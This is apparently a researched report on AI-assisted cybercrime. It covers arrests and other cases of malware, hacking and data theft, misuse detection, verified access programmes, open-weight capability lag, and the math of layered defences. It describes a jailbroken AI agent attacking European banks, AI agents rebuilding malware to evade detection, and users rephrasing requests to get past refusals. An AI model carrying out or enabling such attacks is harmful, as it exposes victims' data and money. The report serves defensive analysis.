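Anthropic says it chose the "most notable and novel" activity for its report and that the cases aren't typical. They can show that some lone criminals now do work that once took a state team, but not how many. The space given to each subject doesn't indicate how common it is either. The report devotes about 37 pages to cyber operations and four to scams and fraud, although investment scams cause the largest losses reported to the FBI.

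### People the police caught

Some of the first arrests involved people who used a chatbot to improve malware. In November 2023, Chinese police detained four people after a company in Hangzhou reported a ransomware attack. The attackers had demanded about $20,000 in the cryptocurrency Tether. According to ZeroSecurity, which cites the South China Morning Post, the four admitted developing versions of the ransomware and using ChatGPT to optimise it. They apparently already knew how to carry out an attack.

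The suspect in a Japanese case the following year looked much more like a novice. The Japan News' *Japanese arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) reports that Tokyo police arrested an unemployed 25-year-old man from Kawasaki. Police believe he used his home computer and smartphone to assemble malware from the answers of several AI systems. The malware was meant to be ransomware.

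The man told police that he wanted to "earn easy money" and thought he "could do anything" with AI, according to Arab News. Police arrested him for creating the malware, not for using it to attack anyone. AI seems to have made him more willing to try, as well as more able, because he expected it to make up for whatever he didn't know.

IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) reports that a 15-year-old in Japan was accused in July 2026 of using ChatGPT to develop software for an attack on Bandai Namco Filmworks. The attack disrupted the company's anime streaming service and deleted more than 46,000 accounts. The alleged offence was obstructing a business, and deleting accounts doesn't require a way to collect money. The teenager's age is weak evidence of a lack of skill, since some 15-year-olds are good programmers.

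#### The Seoul extortion ring

The most informative arrests came in South Korea in October 2026, because the alleged ringleader had hacked companies both before and after he began using AI agents. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that seven suspects allegedly stole 8.2 million pieces of personal data and other records from more than 90 organisations, including hospitals and private academies.

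The ringleader, a 32-year-old man, had studied arts and sport, had no computing degree, and told police that he learned hacking from YouTube videos and blogs, according to a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*. But he was not a novice, since he had worked at a security company from 2019 to 2022, where he carried out practice attacks on clients.

At first he used a conventional tool that scans websites for weaknesses. At the end of August 2026 he began combining an AI coding agent with Artex, a program that tests a network's security by trying to break into it. He then got into 60 companies in 44 days.

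The ring started in September 2025. If it had hacked the other 30 or so organisations before the ringleader adopted agents, its pace rose from about 2.5 organisations a month to about 41, a 16-fold increase. The comparison is rough because he may also have worked more hours or chosen easier targets, but most cases lack this kind of before-and-after evidence.

The ring demanded ransoms totaling 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 companies. Only one company paid, and it sent just 300,000 won (roughly $230), according to ZDNet Korea's report, 박 (2026), *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미*. The agent made it much easier to break in, but getting victims to pay was still the main obstacle. The companies' customers still lost control of their personal data.

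The investigation began with a victim's complaint in June, before the ringleader adopted agents. Police arrested five accomplices between July and September, then caught a man in his twenties who had allegedly given instructions over Telegram. Records of the hacking led them to the ringleader on October 15. He had kept breaking into companies at the faster pace while police were arresting his accomplices.

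The case suggests that AI lets an experienced person attack far more often. It is weaker evidence that AI is lowering the barrier to cybercrime, which is what Seoul police said it showed. The case also doesn't fit the Stand-Alone Complex especially well, since seven people were allegedly involved.

### Attackers known from what they left behind

Artex, the security-testing program used by the Seoul ring, is free and its code is public. In October 2026, Microsoft said that a hacking group linked to China had used Artex to attack hundreds of organisations around the world, as 박 reports.

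Someone also used it against at least five South Korean financial institutions that autumn. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the security company CrowdStrike suspected the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money. The attacker had combined Artex with models from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and xAI, in separate sessions of Claude Code. Police were still trying to determine whether one person or an organised group was responsible.

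By 2025, criminals on the forums had mostly given up on chatbots made for crime. These attackers likewise used ordinary AI models, which they combined with a program that companies can use to test their own security.

In another case, a Chinese-speaking hacker, possibly the same one, reportedly used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) puts the cost at just $50. The attacks may have been sophisticated, as the quoted remark suggests, even if the hacker was unskilled.

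The clearest example of a novice came to light in November 2026. The security company SOCRadar found an unprotected server containing 10 gigabytes of stolen data and the instructions that a French-speaking hacker had given to a jailbroken AI agent. Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* reports that the agent attacked more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls over nine days.

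The hacker wrote in misspelled French and left the technical work to the agent, which wrote its own programs for finding weaknesses, exploiting them and copying data. One instruction read, in translation, "Make me 13 files of 1,000 full records with IBAN, nice and tidy." (An IBAN is an international bank account number.)

The hacker supervised the agent closely, giving it 1,801 instructions. That is about 200 a day, or one every five minutes for 16 hours a day. The agent seems to have made up for the hacker's lack of knowledge more than it saved them work. The hacker also left the evidence where anyone could find it, which is a mistake a novice might make.

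Some criminals have also begun to let AI run their infrastructure. In July 2026, Trend Micro described an operator who used AI to manage a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A short file contained instructions for work that would once have required hiring a specialist. If the authorities shut down a server, the AI could set up another in minutes.

That file comes closer to giving one person the skills of a whole crime gang than anything the forum researchers found. Trend Micro, which sells security software, says a non-technical criminal could use it and that people could easily share such files on forums. This is a prediction, and it doesn't show that a beginner has used one.

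### Why the sources disagree

The sources differ partly because they cover different people. Hughes and colleagues' study covers forums open to anyone, so it misses private groups and people who work alone. The French-speaking hacker could get technical help from an agent without asking anyone on a forum. This may happen more often as agents improve, so researchers could see little change on the forums even as the number of new attackers rises.

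The size of the forum study is a smaller problem. If one AI-related thread in 1,000 described a beginner who had succeeded with AI, a random sample of 300 threads would have about a 74% chance of including none of them, but someone reading 20,000 threads would find about 20 on average. The researchers would therefore probably have noticed even a fairly uncommon success, provided that people wrote about it.

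AI companies can see activity that these people don't write about, but only on the companies' own models. OpenAI can't see what someone does with Claude, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can see what people do with open-weight models. Whoever attacked the South Korean banks used models from several developers, so each developer may have seen only part of the operation.

Companies also decide which cases to publish. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. They note that a rebuttal to one of Anthropic's reports on cyber-espionage suggested the AI-assisted attacks often failed. An AI company may have mixed motives, since a frightening case makes its model look powerful but its safeguards look weak.

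Police know only about the crimes that people report or that officers uncover themselves. Only 15 of the roughly 90 organisations hacked by the Seoul ring had reported it by late October 2026, according to 박. Arrests can also come long after the crime. The man from Kawasaki allegedly made his malware in March 2023, 14 months before police arrested him. With a similar delay, someone who began hacking with an agent in spring 2026 might not appear in police records until the middle of 2027.

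The timing of the forum study matters most for judging beginners. Its data end in December 2025, two months before the release of one of the models that solved all of RAND's hacking challenges. Forum users were mostly describing chatbots, and their complaints fit the poor results that beginners got in RAND's earlier trial. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that a major innovation could change the situation in 2026. The Seoul ringleader had been hacking companies for nearly a year before he switched to agents, and he allegedly targeted most of his victims in the six weeks after the switch.

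## Are these misusers easier or harder to catch?

The Seoul investigation began with a victim's complaint, as it might have before AI agents existed. A crime committed with an AI model still leaves traces on victims' computers and in bank records, but the tool itself leaves a different trail. A misuser who switches from a phishing kit to a hosted chatbot is harder to pick out from the other customers, though the chatbot's developer has a much fuller record of what they did.

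### What each tool leaves behind

| | Phishing kit or booter | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | The seller | The developer | The user |
| What they show | Payments, fake sites created, data collected | Requests and answers, often including the purpose | Whatever the user has not deleted |
| Share of users who are misusers | Nearly all | Tiny | Tiny |
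| What users' crimes have in common | The same pages and code | Often very little | Often very little |
| How police can get the records | Seize the seller's servers | Ask the developer about a particular account | Find and seize the computer |

Police who obtain a phishing kit seller's customer list have a list of suspects, as happened with LabHost. A hosted model's logs can contain better evidence about each person, because offenders explain in their own words what they want done, but police have to know which account to ask about. Investigators who already have a suspect can request data from the model's provider. Anthropic, for example, publishes reports on the government data requests it receives.

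Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no log with its developer. AISI counts this privacy as a benefit of open-weight models, since honest users may also want to keep their data to themselves. But someone who rents a machine to run a stronger model leaves a customer account and a payment record with the rental firm.

The law also helps police more with some tools than with others. Under England's Fraud Act, possessing an article for use in fraud carries up to five years in prison, and "article" includes computer programs and data. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to obtain a hacking tool intending to use it. Japan's Penal Code sets a penalty of up to two years for storing a computer virus, without good reason, in order to run it on other people's machines.

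These laws let police act before anyone has lost money. A phishing kit is strong evidence of its owner's intent, but a chatbot subscription is no evidence of it. Police can still use such laws against what a chatbot helps someone make, as they did when they arrested the man from Kawasaki.

### One billion users and 10,000 misusers

A hypothetical chatbot has 1 billion users, of whom 10,000 are misusers. Its developer builds a detector that catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

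When misusers are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people. If 10,000 out of 1 billion people misuse AI models, a detector that flags 90% of the misusers and 0.1% of everyone else would flag 9,000 misusers and about 1 million innocent people. Fewer than 1% of the people it flags would be guilty.

Misusers are hard to pick out because their share of all users, the base rate, is only 1 in 100,000 here. By contrast, a phishing kit might have 2,000 buyers, of whom 1,980 intend to commit fraud and 20 are researchers, undercover police or merely curious. An officer who picked a buyer at random would have a 99% chance of finding someone who intends to commit fraud, even without a detector.

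The developer could have staff check every alarm. At ten minutes each, this would take more than 90 people working for a year, which a large AI company could afford. But they would read the private conversations of a million innocent people, including some about illness or debt, to find 9,000 misusers.

The false alarms would also fall mostly on certain groups. People who work in or study computer security ask many of the same questions as attackers. If 1 million of the chatbot's users were in this group and they accounted for half of the false alarms, the detector would flag half of these users.

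### Better evidence than a single flag

Developers can improve these odds by combining several kinds of evidence. The figures below continue the same example.

| Evidence | Misusers found | Innocent people flagged | Share who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 9,000 | About 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| One flag from a stricter detector | 5,000 | About 10,000 | 33% |
| Two flags, with unrelated errors | 8,100 | About 1,000 | 89% |
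| Two flags, with related errors | 8,100 | About 100,000 | 7.5% |
| One flag, and a payment card linked to a banned account | 3,600 | About 100 | 97% |

The stricter detector wrongly flags only 0.001% of innocent users, but misses half of the misusers.

A second signal helps greatly if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, but they usually aren't. For example, a penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, will set off both detectors for the same reason. The fourth row assumes that the second detector flags 10% of the innocent people whom the first one flagged, which removes most of the benefit.

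Account history is useful because it is a different kind of evidence. The last row assumes that 40% of the misusers the detector flags have used the same card as an account the company already banned, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the innocent people it flags. Nearly everyone who is flagged and has a matching card is a misuser, but requiring both means the company misses 6,400 of the 10,000 misusers.

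Outside reports can change the base rate. Suppose a hacked company reports the internet address its attacker used, and the AI developer finds 50 accounts that dealt with that address, one of which is the attacker's. The base rate among those accounts is 1 in 50. If the original detector flags one of them, there is about a 95% chance that it belongs to the attacker.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and public sources among the ways the company finds misuse, along with its own staff and detection tools. Anthropic found the North Korean remote workers with help from outside sources like these.

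#### What gives a dangerous user away

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for useful signals among 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential harm.

Signs that investigators have traditionally relied on were poor guides to a user's risk. The correlation with the rest of a user's risk score was only 0.28 for technical skill and 0.27 for the number of attack techniques they asked about, where 1 would be a perfect match. The median user asked about 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues say that five years earlier, such a wide range might have pointed to a mature, well-funded operation.

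The best single marker was using the model to move from one computer to another inside a hacked network. The 54 accounts that did this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this difference comes from the scoring method, which gives the most weight to such hands-on activity. The marker would also miss most misusers, since only 6.5% of the banned accounts did this, and it could flag penetration testers, who do it too.

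### When every copy looks different

Security companies catch a lot of crime by recognising things they have seen before. Hughes and colleagues explain that criminals who work at high volume reuse the same scripts, web pages and messages, which gives defenders characteristic patterns to search for.

If 2,000 people rent the same phishing kit, a security company that finds one fake page may be able to identify code that all the pages share and block every copy. If each person instead asks an AI model for a new page, the company might have to find the pages one at a time. AI-generated emails cause the same problem for spam filters that look for repeated wording.

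Some criminals on the forums were already using AI this way by 2025. Hughes and colleagues found good evidence that people running bots and romance scams, who had long tried to make automated activity look human, had adopted AI to do so.

Hackers want similar help. Of the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 64.7% had used Claude to try to hide malicious files or code from security software. That figure covers only people Anthropic caught, and it doesn't measure how often the hiding worked.

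Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to keep its malware from being detected. The agents checked whether security products recognised the malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. In the past, defenders slowed attackers down whenever they learned to recognise a tool, because someone had to spend time replacing it. Anthropic argues that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, replace their tools faster than defenders can learn to recognise them.

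This was a state-backed group with its own tools. A beginner would probably need somebody else to package such a system for them, and the package might have features that defenders could learn to spot. Defenders may already be able to do something similar with Artex, the free security-testing program that turned up in several of the 2026 attacks. Recognising Artex would help them detect an attack, but it wouldn't show which of the program's many users was responsible.

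Changing the wording or code also doesn't change the steps a crime requires. A fake bank page needs a registered web address, and it has to collect a password and send it to the criminal. Ransomware has to open and encrypt thousands of files. Defenders can look for this behaviour instead of familiar text, but legitimate programs sometimes behave similarly, so defenders again have to deal with false alarms.

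### Careless beginners

An AI agent can do expert work for a beginner who knows nothing about how police trace people. That beginner may pay with their own card, attack from their home internet connection or boast to friends. Booter customers were similarly careless, and few hid their internet addresses.

The French-speaking hacker who robbed European banks was a beginner who left the evidence on an unprotected server. More skilled criminals can be careless too. Another French speaker, described in Anthropic's September report, built a system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys, but exposed the address of a server, a proxy's password and the access codes for several Telegram bots.

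There seem to be no public figures on whether police and AI companies catch a larger share of novices than of experts. Comparing the two shares would require an estimate of how many novices and experts were never caught. Guru and colleagues graded users' technical skill, but only for people Anthropic had already found. If three quarters of those people had been novices, that could mean either that novices are easier to catch or that most misusers are novices.

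The same problem affects trends. The share of banned accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Users may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues accept that better detection could explain some of the rise.

AI could make beginners less careless if they thought to ask for advice and the model gave it. It can do less to hide the trail that getting paid usually leaves through a bank account or a ransom demand.

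Records can also point to the wrong person. In one group of attacks that Anthropic investigated, a criminal used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone who looked up the key's owner would have found the customer it was stolen from.

### Blocking, banning and sharing reports

AI companies can respond to a suspicious request by refusing it, closing the account or telling somebody else. Each does a different amount of damage if the user is innocent.

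Wrongly blocking a request irritates a legitimate user and denies them one answer, but wrongly banning them can cut them off from their saved work and from a tool their job depends on. If the company in the earlier example banned everyone its detector flagged, it would ban about 111 innocent people for every misuser. It therefore makes sense to block requests on fairly weak evidence, but to require much stronger evidence before banning anyone or going to the police.

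Blocking requests also works faster than banning accounts. According to Anthropic, one breach of a software company went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, so a ban the next day would have been too late. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now check requests as they arrive and block prohibited ones, such as those to develop ransomware.

Hughes and colleagues began as critics of AI hype and seem slightly surprised by their "compelling evidence" that guardrails discourage novices from using AI for crime on a large scale. The finding predates the most capable agents, but it fits the experience with booters.

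The more committed users can get around a ban by buying another account from a reseller. A ban also leaves the person free and often unidentified. The 832 accounts in the study were only some of those that Anthropic closed over the year, and the study doesn't report how many led to an arrest.

Anthropic says it shares intelligence about the cases in its September report with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. Sharing matters most when an attacker uses several developers' models, as in the attacks on South Korean banks. But if companies shared lists of suspicious customers, a customer whom one company wrongly flagged could lose access to all the leading models at once and might never learn why.

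### Asking users to identify themselves

In 2026 the leading developers began limiting some hacking-related abilities to people who could show they were defenders. Anthropic uses its Cyber Verification Program to handle requests that could serve either attack or defence, so that security workers can keep using its models.

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the programme began in February with an automated identity check, and OpenAI later added further levels of access for people willing to do more to prove they were defenders. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

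Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals who want this access must show government identification and pass the kind of customer check banks use. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* adds that they need a paid plan, stronger account security and a physical security key. They may ask for help only with systems they own or have permission to test. Existing members who didn't meet the new security requirements by the deadline would go back to ordinary access. Biometric Update gives the deadline as September 1, and OpenAI's help page as October 1.

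A misuser who passes these checks has given the company their name, which should deter many people. The physical key also makes it harder for a criminal to take over a defender's account.

However, verification cannot establish what someone will do later. The alleged leader of the Seoul ring, a former security company employee, might well have passed verification.

The checks are a minor nuisance for a large security firm but a bigger obstacle for a student, hobbyist or volunteer who maintains free software, especially one who lacks suitable identification or cannot afford the subscription. Such people find many of the flaws that companies later fix. To pass the checks, they have to trust somebody with a copy of their identity document, and one of the thefts in Anthropic's September report involved hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers.

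Lawyers and doctors may also switch to open-weight models, run on their own computers, so that no outside company can read their confidential files. The more closely developers monitor their hosted models, the more innocent people will probably do this, which makes private use even weaker evidence of guilt.

### How much time do these controls buy?

All of these controls depend on the developer running the model, so none of them works on an open-weight model, whose files are public. Restricting the strongest hosted models therefore helps mainly until an open-weight model can do the same things.

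Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that delay for hacking in October 2026. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an index that combines the results of cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

| Model | Type | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | Not given | 160 |
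| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, restricted access | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Not given | 171 |

GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scores between closed models from March and April, which were six to seven months old by then. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

AISI's estimate of four to seven months is slightly shorter, perhaps because AISI compared models' release dates, while Epoch AI counted back from October. If GLM-5.3 had already been out for a few weeks, the delay was shorter than six to seven months. The delay on general tests is even shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3.

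The most important cases can differ from the average. By Epoch AI's measure, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview six months after Anthropic announced it. Restricting access to Mythos Preview therefore delayed wide access to that level of capability by at least half a year.

Defenders can use this time to find and fix flaws before more attackers can exploit them. Suppose a company gets access to a restricted model one month after its release, spends two months finding and fixing flaws in its software, and needs two more months for most customers to install the update. Most customers would have the fixes about a month before a comparable open-weight model appears, but a hospital that updates its systems once a year would still be exposed.

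Fixing a flaw can also help attackers for a while. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the updated browser reaches users, and anyone who studies the fix can work out what was wrong. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The victim would have to click only once. The cost is within the budget RAND's scale allows an amateur, and because the model is open-weight, no AI developer would need to know about the attack.

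Restricting access to the strongest models only delays misuse, and the delay starts again with each new model. But six months is long enough to fix many serious flaws, and closed models keep improving too. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the security newsletter Risky Business, therefore goes too far in arguing that open-weight progress has overtaken the debate about who should have the strongest models.

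For fraud, the delay may already be over. Writing to a victim requires much less ability than breaking into a browser, and an uncensored model on a home computer can already write those messages. Identity checks on the strongest hacking models won't affect someone who has a copy of an uncensored model, so police and banks will have to find that person through the victims and the money.

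## Does a larger number of attackers defeat existing defences?

Limits on AI models won't stop everyone who wants to misuse them, so companies and ordinary people have to expect more attempted attacks. In theory, a company can offset an enormous increase in attempts by adding a few more defences, but someone who relies on a single password can't.

### Ten weak defences

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, shows this with a simple model. An attacker has to get past every one of a company's defences, such as passwords, a firewall, antivirus software and limits on what each employee can open. If each of n defences fails with probability p, and attackers make N independent attempts, then:

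chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

Here p^n is the chance that one attempt gets past everything, and (1 − p^n)^N is the chance that all N attempts fail.

In Lohn's example, each defence fails 43% of the time. Ten of them together let through about 1 attempt in 4,600, and the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 0.1%.

Five million attempts against the same ten defences would produce about 1,000 breaches. With 27 such defences, the chance of even one breach falls back below 0.1%. Each extra defence lets the company face about 2.3 times as many attempts at the same risk, so 17 more weak defences offset a millionfold increase in attempts. The company could instead keep its ten defences and improve them until each failed only about 11% of the time.

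Some defences only need to slow an attacker down until somebody notices. If defenders notice an attacker, on average, in the time the attacker needs to get past one defence, the attacker has about a 0.005% chance of getting past ten defences unnoticed. If AI made attackers twice as fast and defenders no faster, that chance would rise to about 0.7%, nearly 150 times as high. If both became twice as fast, each attack would again have about a 0.005% chance, but attackers would have time for twice as many attacks.

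### Attackers who learn from failure

In the basic formula, an attacker learns nothing from failing, but an AI agent might work out what went wrong. In the extreme case, each defence stops the agent only once, so ten defences would last just 20 attempts.

Lohn also models a less extreme case, in which an attacker keeps trying each defence until it breaks, and it then stays broken for that attacker. Getting past n defences takes an average of n(1 − p)/p failed attempts. Each attempt also gives the defender a chance, d, of detecting the attacker, throwing them out and repairing everything they broke. The chance that one attacker gets all the way through unnoticed is:

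(1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p)

An attacker facing 15 defences that each fail 5% of the time will make about 285 failed attempts before getting past them all. If the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each failed attempt, only about 1 attacker in 2 million gets through. The table shows what happens when 100,000 people try, and how much the result depends on each number.

| Situation | Chance of at least one breach |
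|---|---|
| 15 defences, 5% detection, 100,000 attackers | 4% |
| Twice as many attackers | 9% |
| Twice as many defences | 0.000002% |
| Half the chance of detection | Almost 100% |

Lohn emphasises that small improvements in defence can offset huge numbers of attackers. The last row shows that a small decline in defence can have an equally large effect in the other direction. A company that never looks for intruders will eventually lose to even a single attacker who learns.

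Lohn had sounded more worried five months earlier, in a December 2025 op-ed. It warned that layered defences could break down against adaptive attackers working at large scale, according to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025). Both views could be right, depending on how well the defender detects attacks.

### When one mistake opens several doors

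Multiplying the failure rates of several defences gives the chance that an attack gets past all of them only if they fail independently, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. If one attempt in 1,000 turns up an administrator's password that opens everything, 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance of success, and adding more defences that the same password opens does not lower that chance.

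In January and February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker used at least two commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, according to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). The attacker guessed commonly used passwords on devices that anyone could reach over the internet and that required only a password, and did not exploit any flaws in the firewalls.

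Each firewall held a file containing other passwords, a map of the network and the rules for what traffic to allow. In at least one case, the attacker may have found the password to the network's most powerful account there, because somebody had reused it. Breaking into the firewall therefore weakened the layers of defence behind it, even though the layers were supposed to be separate.

The attempts may not be independent either, which would help defenders. Lohn notes that the copies of a computer worm usually all succeed or all fail against a given target, because they do the same thing. Thousands of beginners who give similar instructions to the same AI agent may also repeat one another's attacks, in which case 5,000 attempts might be little more dangerous than five.

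### Who can afford more defences?

Lohn's solution takes money and staff, and extra defences can slow everyday work. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) asked 2,112 British businesses about their defences between August and December 2025. The first column mostly reflects businesses with fewer than ten staff, since most businesses are that small.

| | All businesses | Medium (50–249 staff) | Large (250 or more) |
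|---|---|---|---|
| Require a second login step, such as a code | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Do any monitoring of users or systems | 48% | 80% | 91% |
| Have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Have controls in all five areas of a basic government standard | 24% | 51% | 70% |
| Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 43% | 65% | 69% |

About half of businesses do no monitoring at all, so they have little chance of detecting an attacker who learns by trying again.

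Among businesses with fewer than ten staff, 44% have an outside security provider. This gives them expertise they couldn't employ themselves, but a break-in at one provider could expose many customers. Some of the firewalls in the AWS case appeared to belong to such providers.

### Repairs are getting slower

Lohn assumes that a company repairs its defences as soon as it discovers an attacker, but companies often take much longer to fix even flaws they know criminals are using. In 2025, organisations completely fixed only 26% of the entries on a US government list of flaws under attack, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026). The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

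The typical organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to fix, so it may have fixed a smaller share without doing less work. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, repeats Verizon's comparison to a treadmill that is speeding up. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied the data and sells products for managing such flaws.

AI could add to the backlog of unfixed flaws by finding more of them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* argues that AI reduces the number of flaws only if defenders can fix the ones it finds. A company that can fix only 60 of the 100 flaws reported to it each month won't become safer if an AI model reports 200.

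The AI-assisted attacks that Verizon examined mostly used familiar techniques. Fewer than 2.5% of its observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques seen in at most one known piece of malware. Existing defences, where installed and maintained, should therefore work against most of these attacks. However, Verizon's data end in November 2025, before the strongest current agents came out.

### People with one defence

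Many people protect an account with only a password, or rely on their own judgement to spot a scam. The table compares one good defence with two of the same quality and with Lohn's ten weak ones.

| Independent attempts | One defence that fails 1% of the time | Two such defences | Ten that fail 43% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 5% | 10% |

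The person with one defence is fairly safe against five attempts but has a 39% chance of losing to at least one of 50. With a second defence, such as a login code that a thief can't easily get, the risk over 50 attempts is 0.5%.

The 39% figure is correct only if the person has an independent 1% chance of falling for each scam. If instead 1 person in 100 believes nearly every scam and the other 99 never do, 50 attempts will catch about the same people as five. Phishers would then be competing for the same victims, as Herley and Florêncio describe. The real risk probably lies between these two cases, and it may rise if AI models can tailor each message to its reader.

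#### Do small organisations suffer more?

In the British survey, large businesses were more likely than small ones to report an attack, probably because they have more people to receive phishing emails and more staff to notice them. A business with 300 employees might have 60 times as many inboxes as one with five, yet large businesses were less than twice as likely as the smallest to report an attack.

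Attacks did not appear to surge either. The share of businesses reporting an attack fell from 50% in 2023/24 to 43% the next year and stayed there, although some interviewees thought phishing had become easier and more common. Most attacks did little damage, and the median cost businesses reported for their most disruptive attack was £0.

About 96% of the ransomware victims whose size was known had fewer than 1,000 employees, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026). Nearly all organisations are that small, so this figure doesn't show that criminals prefer small targets. If 99.5% of organisations had fewer than 1,000 employees, each larger one would be about eight times as likely to be a victim as each smaller one.

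Small organisations seem less able to stop an attack once it begins. In Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 34% of organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped an attack before criminals could encrypt their data or extort them, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. Sophos sells security software, and its survey leaves out the smallest businesses.

A serious attack also costs a small business more in proportion to its revenue. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), which used American insurance claims from 2019 to 2025, found that the worst 2.5% of claims among businesses with revenue below $25 million cost more than 7% of a year's revenue. For larger businesses, the equivalent threshold was no more than 2%. These figures cover only insured organisations, and uninsured ones may well have weaker defences.

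### Which offenders does each measure stop?

Extra defences protect whoever installs them. Other measures reduce the number of people who try, or stop them from getting paid.

| Measure | Offenders it affects most | Measured effect | How they can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing security updates | Anyone who relies on published flaws | The attacker in the AWS case repeatedly failed against updated systems | Find a system nobody has updated |
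| Payment delays and checks on money mules | Anyone who needs a bank transfer, including professionals | FBI freezes stopped 58% of the money involved in 2025 | Ask for cryptocurrency |
| Model guardrails | Beginners who give up easily | About one in five AI users in RAND's trial needed three or more follow-ups to get past a refusal | Rephrase the request or switch models |
| Warnings | People who haven't offended yet, or think the act is legal | Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months | Ignore them |

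These results aren't directly comparable. The FBI figure measures money and comes from cases that people reported quickly, so it may overstate what a general payment delay would achieve. The guardrail figure measures inconvenience, not crimes prevented.

A measure can greatly reduce the number of offenders while hardly reducing crime. In a hypothetical example, 900 beginners commit a total of 100 frauds a year, and 100 professionals commit 900. Warnings that deterred half the beginners would cut the number of offenders by 45% but frauds by only 5%. A payment delay that blocked 40% of all frauds would prevent eight times as many as the warnings, even if no offenders gave up.

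If AI agents made the beginners ten times as productive, the beginners would commit 1,000 frauds a year, and the same warnings would prevent 500 of 1,900 frauds, or 26%. Guardrails and warnings could therefore become more useful as beginners become more capable, provided that beginners remain as easy to deter, but success might make them more committed.

If a bank's payment controls block 40% of fraudulent transfers, a gang can make up the loss by attempting 67% more. AI makes the extra attempts cheaper, but the gang may still run out of money mules to receive the transfers.

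### Do blocked offenders stop or go elsewhere?

Criminologists call it displacement when a preventive measure moves crime to another place, time, target or method. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) argues that displacement could matter especially online, where criminals can move their operations with almost no effort or expense. Unlike a burglar, a hacker doesn't have to travel to reach another target.

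In the AWS case, the attacker's notes recorded repeated failures against systems with up-to-date software or closed connections. When the AI's plan didn't work, the attacker couldn't adapt and moved on to easier targets.

Whether better defences at some businesses put the others at greater risk depends on what limits the attacker. If a gang has time to extort only 20 businesses a month, chosen from 400 that haven't installed an update, each has a 5% chance of being a victim that month. If 200 of them install the update, the gang still finds 20 victims among the rest, whose risk doubles to 10%.

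If the gang used AI agents to attack all 400 businesses in the same month, updates at 200 of them would mean 200 fewer victims. The gang couldn't replace them with the other 200, because it would already be attacking those. Displacement may therefore matter less when attacks are cheap enough to reach everyone. The AWS attacker was scanning the internet for any exposed device, and would probably have reached many of the easier targets anyway.

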